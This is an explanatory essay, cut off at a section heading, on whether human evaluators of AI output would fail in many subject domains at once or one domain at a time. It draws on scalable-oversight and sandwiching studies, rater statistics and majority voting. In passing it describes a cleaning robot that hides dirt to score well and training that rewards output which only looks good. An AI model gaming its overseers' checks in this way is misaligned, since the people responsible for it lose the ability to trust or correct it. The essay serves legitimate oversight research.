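# How to measure whether human evaluators of AI fail in many subject domains at once

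## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people to check their outputs, and many businesses that use AI also check outputs themselves. A person who judges whether an AI output is correct or good is an evaluator, or rater. Evaluators make mistakes, and they will probably make more as AI systems produce longer and harder work. It is much less clear how those mistakes will spread across subjects. Evaluators might become unreliable in law, medicine and mathematics at about the same time, or in one subject years before the others.

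Suppose an evaluator approves three pieces of AI work that each contain an error. The first is a legal memo advising that a customer may cancel a contract, based on a clause that an amendment deletes forty pages later. The second is medical advice that recommends ibuprofen to a patient whose medication list includes warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous. The third is a mathematical proof that divides by a quantity that could be zero.

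The evaluator's three misses alone don't show whether they had three causes or one. Perhaps she did not know that an amendment overrides the original text, had never learned about the two drugs, and had not been taught to be suspicious of division in a proof. But she also had only an afternoon for all three documents, was skimming by page twenty, and had to connect two things that were far apart to catch each error, which could explain all three misses just as well.

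The first story is that the evaluator has a knowledge gap, meaning they lack the facts or methods of one domain, a subject area with its own body of knowledge, such as contract law or surgery. The second is that the evaluator faces a general limit, such as attention, working memory or reading time, which affects evaluation in any subject. A course in pharmacology would have prevented the second miss if the first story is true, but would have made little difference if the second story is.

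Researchers make similar distinctions between general limits and knowledge gaps, though they don't always divide the cases the same way. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) names five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Two of them, "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification", correspond closely to a general limit and a knowledge gap, respectively. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) instead separates tractable problems from fundamental ones. It classes simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and tasks that people judge badly even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental. The fundamental cases may not involve a knowledge gap. An evaluator who has every relevant fact and still cannot follow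 the argument has probably run into a general limit, which more time will not remove.

### Scalable oversight

The wider research problem is called scalable oversight. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a problem of limited time. Suppose a developer wants to train a robot to clean an office. The best training signal would be how happy the user is with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Developers therefore use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can score well by hiding the dirt.

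Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Under this definition the overseer may be unable to judge the work however long she takes, whereas in the 2016 definition she only lacked the time. Both definitions are still in use, and they differ in roughly the same way as the two stories about the memo, the prescription and the proof.

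Evaluators' accuracy matters first in training, where developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's outputs and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the ways people can introduce systematic error into these ratings. Random slips matter less, since they tend to cancel out over many ratings. But if most raters overlook the same kind of mistake, training does not teach the model to avoid it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors that people make under time pressure also pass into the trained system, so that training comes to reward behaviour that looks good but isn't.

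It matters again in deployment, when people approve an AI agent's actions or audit what it has done. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect careful human oversight to be too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, and they describe handing most of it to cheaper AI judges. People would still have to decide whether the AI judges are any good and look at the cases they flag. Oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi and colleagues put it. AISI points out that a human auditor may see a stream of material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and that auditors of automated AI research will often be unfamiliar with the code under review. The same auditor may therefore face both a general limit on attention and a knowledge gap.

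### Sandwiching studies

Failures of oversight are hard to study because an evaluator who cannot spot an error also cannot report that she missed it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed getting around this by choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and then looking for a method that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. This approach is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

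Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal, which nobody had yet tried, into an experimental design with three parties:

- The experts have all the skills and knowledge that the task requires and judge in good faith. They stay out of the way until the end, when they assess how well the others did.
- The model has most or all of the ability the task requires, but nobody can count on it to use that ability as intended.
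- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. They may use the model in any way they like and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.

A sandwiching study is an experiment in which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who supply the correct answers. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a textbook. These participants are in the position everyone may be in once models outperform the best specialists, except that in the experiment a clinician can count the mistakes afterwards.

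In their first study, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. The answer key makes the study easier and less expensive to run, but it limits the method to questions whose answers are already settled.

Whether failures spread across domains depends a lot on why the evaluators are non-experts. In Cotra's examples, they mostly lack knowledge: people who cannot code supervise a coding model, people who know very little economics or physics supervise a model that answers questions in those fields, and people who speak only one of two languages supervise a translator. A reader pointed out in a comment on Cotra's post that an easier way to produce a non-expert is to take someone who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts.

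Bowman and colleagues used both kinds of weakness. One task drew on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other drew on QuALITY, a reading test built on stories of about 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer its questions after reading the story, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed only five minutes. Both groups of participants have the same name in this design, although the MMLU group faced knowledge gaps and the QuALITY group faced a general limit.

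Recent papers still group limited attention with lack of expertise when explaining why evaluators struggle. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to people who describe the software they want in plain language and leave a model to write it. Its non-experts cannot reliably check the result because of "limited cognitive bandwidth or insufficient software development expertise". *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with scientists who use AI in their research, likewise attributes the difficulty of checking to bounded attention and domain-specific expertise together. Researchers testing whether some form of assistance helps a struggling evaluator can reasonably leave these causes combined, since the reason for the struggle may not matter to them. But combining them makes it much harder to tell whether evaluators who struggle in one domain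 will also struggle in another.

### Two rival predictions

The broad-wave hypothesis is that human evaluators will become unreliable in many domains within a short span, because they will first reach limits that all people share. The domain-by-domain hypothesis is that evaluators will fail at widely different times in different domains, because they will first reach gaps in their knowledge. (Both names are working labels, not established terms.) Every evaluator has both kinds of limits, and the hypotheses differ on which kind evaluators will reach first as AI output becomes more difficult.

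The argument that human evaluators could fail in many domains at once starts from the limits they share. A surgeon and a contract lawyer know different things, but they have the same number of hours in the day and roughly the same capacity to keep a long argument in mind, and increasingly the same few AI models write for both of them. If those models produce longer and more intricate work in every subject, the surgeon and the lawyer will run out of attention at about the same time, whatever each of them knows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this argument most directly in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, where they hold that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of that output is beyond expert understanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the conditions reviewers work in. The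 details they need are dense and lengthy, arrive fast, and are scattered across components that can change or disappear. Evaluators may also share biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) cites the biases that human researchers share as one reason why separate pieces of research can go wrong together.

This argument has a gap, because Bodkin and colleagues write about AI laboratories, where the product is largely code and machines write it faster than anyone can read it. A clinic that receives one page of advice per patient does not have this problem. Even if attention is the limit that matters in every domain, software could reach that limit years before medicine does. A broad wave therefore also requires the demands on attention to rise together across domains.

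The hypothesis also assumes that a person's abilities in different subjects are related. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, as writing that a person's abilities, unlike those of AI, are "all highly correlated" and rise together until adulthood. If that is right, a person who checks contracts badly will probably check proofs badly too. But Karpathy was describing childhood development in a social media post, and "correlated" can mean several things. Even if abilities grow together in childhood, trained adults may not all reach their limits together.

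The argument that evaluators fail domain by domain starts from the fact that people study different subjects. One commenter under Cotra's post compared the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows roughly what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but the contract is usually worse than one an owner with legal training would have gotten. The commenter added that this problem is centuries old and still has no good solution in practice. More time to read the contract would not help the owner much, because she does not know what to look for.

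The case also depends on AI ability being uneven, which Karpathy called "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the metaphor to a 2023 paper by Ethan Mollick and others. That paper described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem no harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI passed expert baselines on bounded, well-specified tasks such as graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, while people remained better at physical tasks and at staying reliable over long projects. If models surpass specialists' knowledge at different times in different fields, the specialists should also fail at different times.

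This argument has weak points. An expert may still be able to judge the work of an AI that outperforms her, just as a mathematician can often check a proof that she could never have found. The unevenness may also be temporary. Margondai and colleagues estimate that, where AI has overtaken experts, it took about one to two years to rise from well below their level, and they note that the remaining human advantages have been shrinking. Metz quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying, "The valleys in the technology are closing." If they close quickly enough, knowledge gaps could open in dozens of domains within a few years, which on a coarse timescale would look just like a broad wave. Something like this may have happened already for lay evaluators. Another commenter under Cotra's post observed in 2021 that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, arguably knew more than the average person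 about mechanics and chemistry as well as medicine. A test therefore has to identify the cause of the failures as well as their dates, because the dates alone cannot decide between the hypotheses.

### What depends on the answer

If the broad-wave hypothesis is right, a fall in the accuracy of people who review AI-written code is a warning to hospitals, courts and auditors. They would have little time to act, and they would all be looking for help at once. If the domain-by-domain hypothesis is right, a hospital could learn almost nothing from the same fall. It would have to test its own evaluators on its own material, and good results in one department would not show that evaluators in another were reliable. But regulators could deal with one field at a time and apply the lessons to the next.

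The answer also affects whom to hire. If knowledge gaps caused the three misses, a lawyer, a pharmacist and a mathematician would probably have caught them, and the organisation should spend its money on specialists. If lapses of attention caused them, three specialists with the same crowded afternoon might well have signed the same three documents. It would make more sense to demand shorter outputs, allow more hours, or divide the reading among more people.

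Lack of knowledge and limited attention are hard to separate as explanations, because knowledge reduces the attention a task requires. A pharmacist who sees ibuprofen and warfarin together recognizes the conflict without having to work it out. Specialists could therefore outperform lay evaluators even when attention is the limit, so a study that found this would not show that lay evaluators failed because they lacked knowledge.

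## Four kinds of correlated failure and which one to measure

The word "correlated" can describe at least four different patterns in evaluators' mistakes. Suppose researchers ask a group of raters to check a few hundred AI outputs from several domains, some easy and some hard, and already know which outputs are correct. They can mark each judgement right or wrong in a grid with one row per rater and one column per output. All four patterns can be found in this grid, but each takes a different calculation.

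- Rater correlation is the tendency of people who evaluate poorly in one domain to evaluate poorly in another. Researchers work out each rater's accuracy in law and in medicine, then check whether the people with low scores in law also have low scores in medicine.
- Threshold synchrony is how close together the failure thresholds of different domains lie on a common scale. A failure threshold is the output difficulty at which accuracy in a domain falls below a stated level, such as 75%. This calculation averages over raters and compares domains.
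- Shared item errors are mistakes that different raters make on the same output. Researchers look for columns where many raters went wrong together.
- Clustering of lapses is the tendency of one rater's mistakes to bunch together within a session. To find it, researchers also need to know the order in which she judged the outputs.

The broad-wave hypothesis is a claim about threshold synchrony. Evaluators will become unreliable in many domains within a short span only if those domains have failure thresholds that lie close together and, as the comparison of software with a clinic showed, AI output becomes harder to evaluate in all of them at a similar pace. Rater correlation is not a substitute for measuring threshold synchrony, because domains can fail together when rater correlation is absent and far apart when it is strong.

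### Two toy cases

A hypothetical group of raters can follow any argument of up to 20 reasoning steps but misjudges every longer one, whatever the subject. Its accuracy in law, medicine and mathematics drops from 100% to zero at the same number of steps, so threshold synchrony is perfect.

Rater correlation can't be estimated here. A correlation coefficient is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Every rater has the same score in law, and every rater has the same score in medicine, so the calculation is zero divided by zero. In a real study, misclicks and lucky guesses would make the scores differ slightly, and the researchers would get a number near zero. They might well report it as evidence against a broad wave, even though the broad wave is real in this example.

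Suppose raters differ in diligence, and the average rater starts to fail at difficulty 2 in law and 8 in surgery. Each rater's breaking point in law is 2, plus an amount for her diligence, plus an amount specific to her and law. Her breaking point in surgery is 8, plus the same amount for diligence, plus an amount specific to her and surgery. Suppose these amounts are independent, with a variance of 0.6 for diligence and 0.4 for each domain-specific amount. Breaking points in each domain then have a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from diligence, so breaking points in law and surgery correlate at 0.6 across raters.

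Most psychologists would call a correlation of 0.6 strong. But it doesn't measure the gap between 2 and 8, because the formula subtracts each domain's average before comparing the raters. If surgery's threshold moved to 80, the correlation would still be 0.6. A hospital would be badly wrong to infer from this figure that its own reviewers are about to fail because legal reviewers have.

Raters seem to differ in diligence. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) studied raters who mark errors in machine translations. It added false error marks to earlier annotations and asked the raters to revise those annotations. On average they removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in place. If those raters are equally lax with contracts and prescriptions, a study of all three domains would find a sizeable rater correlation wherever the thresholds lay.

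*Binet's Error*, an article on the history of intelligence testing, distinguishes what makes one item harder than another from why some people do better than others, and criticizes psychologists for neglecting the first question in favor of the second. This distinction explains why threshold synchrony and rater correlation can differ, since the first concerns what makes evaluation hard and the second concerns how people differ. Rater correlation can offer a clue to causes. If attention is what limits evaluators, and some people have more of it, the same people should struggle in every domain. But differences in effort or pay would produce the same pattern. Testing the broad-wave hypothesis itself requires plotting accuracy against difficulty in each domain and comparing the difficulty levels at which accuracy falls.

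### The reliability paradox

The raters who all fail at 20 steps are an extreme version of a problem psychologists encounter with real people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "red" is printed in blue. This effect is among the most dependable in psychology, but it is only a fair way to find out who is easily distracted, and some equally dependable effects are useless for that purpose.

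Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave seven well-established tasks to undergraduates, who came back about three weeks later and did the same tasks again. The researchers wanted to know whether the people who showed a large effect in one session also showed a large effect in the other. Their measure was the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

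For the slowing in the Stroop task, it was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another, and it ranged from 0 to 0.82 across all the main effects they studied. One of the zeros was for an effect in which people see a large letter made of small ones and tend to respond faster to the large letter. The effect was strong and about the same size in both sessions, but a student's result in one session did not predict her result in the other.

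The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the error variance is 4 and sessions make no difference. If the variance between people is 16, the ICC is 16/20, or 0.8. If the variance between people is only 1, the ICC is 1/5, or 0.2, even though the measurement is just as precise. Experimenters call an effect reliable when it appears in nearly everyone, while researchers who study individuals call a measure reliable when it ranks people consistently. Hedge and colleagues point out that these can be opposites, because the more alike people are, the harder it is to rank them consistently.

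A limit on attention or memory that all evaluators share to about the same degree shows clearly in their average scores but barely in their rankings. Rater correlation may therefore be lowest when the broad-wave hypothesis is most nearly true. Hiring could make this worse. A company that tests its raters and dismisses the careless ones is left with raters who differ less, which lowers the correlation between domains even if the shared limit doesn't change.

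Better tests help somewhat. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of the Stroop task and similar tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. This suggests that the older tasks were partly to blame for the unreliable measurements, and that careful test design could detect differences between evaluators, if they exist, that a crude study would lose in noise.

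### Where a general factor comes from

The history of intelligence research is a good reason to be careful in interpreting positive correlations between evaluation scores in every pair of domains. Such correlations may not mean that one underlying capacity, perhaps attention, determines how well people evaluate anything, or that this capacity will fail in every domain at once.

People who do better than average on one cognitive test tend to do better on all the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that a single statistical factor, which he named *g*, could summarise this pattern. Many researchers have since treated *g* as a real mental capacity that causes the scores. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, separate two ways of reading such a factor. It could be a real cause,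 as temperature is of the correlated readings on a set of thermometers, or only a summary, like an economic index calculated from many correlated numbers. The correlations alone don't show which of these *g* is. Van Bork and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, argue that any data with a positive manifold will support a general-factor model, whether or not a general factor produced them.

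Godfrey Thomson proposed one alternative in 1916, now called sampling theory, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. Suppose that checking contracts, checking prescriptions and checking proofs each use ten independent processes of equal importance. Each pair of tasks shares four processes, but no process is used in all three. Each pair then correlates at 4/10, or 0.4. A single-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with each task correlating at about 0.63 with the factor, yet a weakness in any one process would affect at most two of the tasks.

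The mutualism model, which van der Maas introduced, has no shared processes at all. Abilities help one another to grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, and the reverse. In the model each ability $x_i$ grows at a rate $a_i$ towards its own ceiling $K_i$, with help of strength $M_{ij}$ from each other ability $x_j$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

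Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$. Each ability settles at its own ceiling plus a boost from the others. If two abilities have unrelated ceilings that vary equally from person to person, and each boosts the other with a strength of 0.2, they end up correlated at about 0.38. Van der Maas and colleagues note that when all the boosts are equal, the model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single common factor.

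*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* provides some direct evidence for mutualism. The study followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a *g* model did. Mutualism could explain Karpathy's observation that a person's abilities rise together while they grow up.

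Process overlap theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is the modern relative of Thomson's idea most relevant to evaluation. It holds that tests draw on a set of general processes, mostly those that control attention in working memory, together with processes specific to a subject. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory includes no single process that every item requires. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one general process cannot make up for weakness in another, though specific processes within a subject can make up for each other. If that is right, attention could be a bottleneck in a great many evaluation tasks even if there is no general ability to evaluate, so doubts about *g* are not in themselves a reason to doubt that a broad wave could happen.

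Defenders of a common cause have several replies. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticized sampling theory, arguing that some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, although a narrow test should sample few processes, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although the theory predicts general decline. Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism on the grounds that *g* is already stable at age three, before abilities have had long to strengthen each other. Van der Maas and Kan answered that his main premise was mistaken. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) treats Kovacs and Conway's theory as support for *g*. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* suggests that *g* may only summarize many separate biological causes and still behave like a single cause at the level of psychology.

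Genetic studies have not settled the matter either. *Genetics and intelligence differences* reports that many of the same genes influence very different abilities. This could reflect a common cause, but the paper notes that several causal models could explain it. In *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function*, a single genetic factor fitted 12 cognitive tests poorly, while three correlated factors fitted them well.

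We can test the broad-wave hypothesis before the debate over *g* is settled. Even if the defenders of *g* are right, *g* explains why some people score higher than others, which doesn't show that domains fail together. The scores of the raters who differed in diligence also had a common cause, yet one of their domains failed at 2 and the other at 8.

### Shared errors and majority votes

An organisation that worries about its evaluators often asks three people to check each output and then uses the majority judgement. How much this helps depends on whether the three people make the same mistakes.

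Suppose each of three raters is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time. Under Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, adding more such raters would bring the majority's accuracy ever closer to 100%. If all three raters instead make errors on exactly the same outputs, the second and third add nothing and the majority is right only 70% of the time. The organisation would also have a harder time noticing these shared errors, because every verdict would be unanimous, including the 30% that are wrong. When errors are independent, about 93% of unanimous verdicts are right.

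Keeping the raters apart does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other still see the same evidence and have often learned the same methods, so whatever misleads one of them will tend to mislead the rest. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the task. Every program passed more than 99% of a million tests, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarizes the theory that followed, which is that some inputs are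 hard for everyone, even when people work separately.

Hard items limit how accurate a panel can be. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of outputs, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleading catches most people. Their average accuracy is 70%, and a majority vote of three raters is right 76% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 81% with 13 raters, then falls back towards 80% as the panel grows, because larger panels are more likely to get the misleading outputs wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, with enough voters, the majority's error rate settles at the share of cases in which the typical voter does worse than a coin toss.

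Real panels fall between the extremes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three AI classifiers with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers and again found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Even so, groups of three programs that voted failed on average about a third as often as single programs.

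People may share fewer errors than AI models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge how short texts relate to each other and found that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. By the same calculation, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The human figure is probably too high because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 annotators. Mistakes that most people make, which are the ones a panel can't outvote, would have counted as correct answers.

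Medicine offers a better test because whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what the majority thinks. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) pooled separate radiologists' readings of mammograms and caught more cancers than single radiologists did. At least in that task, then, another expert will see much of what one expert misses.

Under the broad-wave hypothesis, shared item errors determine how bad a wave would be. If evaluators in every field start to fail through scattered lapses, they will miss different things, and a second reader will help. But if they fail like the raters who can't follow a 21st step, they will all miss the same things, and paying for more readers of the same kind won't help.

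### Lapses within a session

The evaluator who approved the memo, the prescription and the proof in one afternoon may just have been tired or distracted. Suppose she misses one error in ten. If her misses are scattered at random, she will miss all three errors about one time in a thousand. If they all fall on the one afternoon in ten when she is tired or distracted, she will miss all three one time in ten. Her overall accuracy is the same in both cases. So three domains can seem to fail together even if their failure thresholds are far apart and she is no worse than other evaluators.

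Clustered lapses can also mislead a study. If every rater judges the legal outputs first and the medical ones last, fatigue will look like a lower threshold in medicine. There is little direct evidence on how strongly lapses cluster when people check AI output. The closest comes from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators who saw three errors at the start of a batch of AI suggestions later overcorrected slightly more than others, though the effect may be spurious. This is mildly reassuring about first impressions, but it doesn't show whether fatigue or distraction makes lapses cluster.

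An organisation can choose what to measure by starting from the decision it faces:

| Practical question | Quantity to measure | What the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| If reviewers of AI-written code start to fail, should hospitals expect the same soon? | Threshold synchrony | Whether a failure in one field is a warning to others |
| Will someone who checks contracts well also check medical advice well? | Rater correlation | Whether one hiring test can serve several domains |
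| Will a second or third reader catch what the first one missed? | Shared item errors | Whether to pay for more readers or for a different kind of check |
| Is it safe to give one person several critical documents in one afternoon? | Clustering of lapses | How to schedule work and breaks, and in what order a study should present its items |

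## What studies over several domains have found so far

To measure any of the four patterns well, researchers need the same people to check many outputs in each of several domains. Three research groups have partly done this. They had people answer questions from several subjects, usually with an AI model's help, to learn whether a person and a model do better together than either does alone. None set out to learn whether evaluators fail in many domains at once, and none reports how well accuracy in one domain predicts accuracy in another, but some of their results are still relevant.

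### Too little knowledge or too little time

In their 2022 sandwiching study, Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and split them evenly between two tasks. One group answered MMLU exam questions on subjects they lacked knowledge of, and the other had only five minutes to work with the stories in QuALITY. Everyone answered 100 questions with a chat model's help and then a different 100 alone. Each question had four choices, so guessing would score 25%.

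| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

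On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points above the model's best score. People working alone did almost equally badly on both, but that isn't evidence that the two kinds of limit occur together, because the researchers chose the five-minute limit. With half an hour per story, the QuALITY scores would presumably have been far higher and the MMLU scores no different.

Nobody did both tasks, so the study can't supply a rater correlation. In each group, one person working alone did much better than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU against an average of 57%, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. The researchers left both people out of the results because neither was really a non-expert. They described the first as unusually talented at trivia and the second as unusually talented at speed-reading. It would be very useful to know how the first would score on QuALITY. Even if the groups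 had swapped tasks, leaving out the best performers would have hidden a correlation, just as dismissing careless raters does.

The combined votes are more informative, because they depend on whether people make the same mistakes. If four people were each right 48.6% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong choices, their most popular answer would be right about 62% of the time. On the timed stories, the real vote was right only 50% of the time. The same calculation for MMLU gives 74%, and the real vote reached 66%. So pooling helped people who lacked knowledge, presumably because they had different gaps, and hardly helped people who had run out of time. This fits the idea that shared limits produce shared errors, but it is only a hint. There were just four people and 100 questions per task, and the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence,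 which poorly matched accuracy on the timed stories.

With the model's help, the pattern reversed. Pooling added nine points on QuALITY and fewer than three on MMLU, as would happen if the MMLU group were all repeating the model's mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and found some support for this. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model, for instance by asking about each answer choice separately. But on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for questions they got wrong. In a replication that the original researchers ran with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.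 The researchers suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't.

That strategy could account for the entire gain. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores 43% plus a quarter of the remaining 57%, or about 57%, which matches the real participants' score. If she instead accepts the model's answer to every question she can't answer, without evaluating it, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she scores 43% plus 57% of 57%, or about 75%. The real participants scored 75.4%. The transcripts don't prove that this happened, since people may also talk for longer about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often whatever their strategy.

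For QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. Participants could not have known the answers beforehand, because the questions were about the plots of stories they had just been given. Some checked what the model told them by asking it for a quotation and then searching the story for it.

If this reading is right, the two tasks differ in how long human help will last. People supplied facts that the model lacked on MMLU, and this help will shrink as models learn more, probably at different times in different subjects. On QuALITY, the model made up for people's limited reading time, and similar help might work equally well on a contract or a patient's file.

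### One question per domain

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on questions that few participants could answer from memory. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The Lojban questions asked which of two sentences was grammatical. Participants guessed, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question.

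Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both choices before the conversation. This group scored 73% and the others 69%. The difference was not statistically reliable overall, but the group that had read the arguments did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong.

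Participants also took four tests of reasoning, and the results come closest to evidence of a general limit. Accuracy on the main questions correlated at 0.25 with a numeracy test and at 0.15 with a test of syllogisms, but showed no reliable correlation with a set of trick questions or a block-pushing logic puzzle. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the differences in accuracy between people. The true relationship could be a good deal stronger, because a score out of four is a very rough measure of anyone's accuracy. But it may not have much to do with reasoning, since someone who hurries through a law question will probably hurry through a numeracy test as well.

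Recchia and colleagues had planned larger statistical models that would separate the effects of the person, the question and the topic. The model of whether answers were correct failed to converge, so the software never settled on a best estimate. The model of how much probability participants gave to the correct answer had a singular fit, which usually means that the software estimated one source of variation as zero. Four answers per person are too few to conclude from this that everyone was equally good.

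More participants would not have solved the problem, because nobody answered two questions from the same domain. Suppose that getting a contract law question right correlates at only 0.05 with getting a medical question right. There are at least two ways this could come about:

- Two questions from the same domain would also correlate at 0.05. In that case the people who are good at law are the same people who are good at medicine, and the figure is low only because any single answer involves so much luck. The rater correlation is 0.05/0.05, or 1.
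- Two questions from the same domain would correlate at 0.25. Then people have real strengths in particular subjects, and the rater correlation is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

A general limit that varies from person to person would look like the first case, and knowledge gaps would look like the second. If the researchers asked one question per domain, they would collect the same data in both cases.

The choice of questions also distorts any correlation between domains. Each participant received three questions that GPT-3.5 got right and one that it got wrong, so someone who accepts every answer makes exactly one mistake. If that mistake is in medicine, her other three answers must be right. If the wrong answer is equally likely to fall in any domain, accuracy in one domain correlates with accuracy in another at −1/3 across many such people, even though they all behave identically. A reanalysis would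 have to use either the first guesses, which contain very little information, or only the questions that the model got right.

The experiment also doesn't show whether evaluators start to fail in several domains at once, because the researchers tested GPT-3.5 in various fields, kept four in which it was right about 75% of the time, and don't report human accuracy by topic.

One result does suggest a skill that carries over between subjects. Each of the 192 participants received one wrong answer from the model, and 72 of them still reached the right answer. In 40 of those 72 cases, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Noticing a contradiction takes attention and patience but little knowledge of law or medicine. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working, since a more capable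 model could be wrong without contradicting itself.

### When every rater sees the same AI answer

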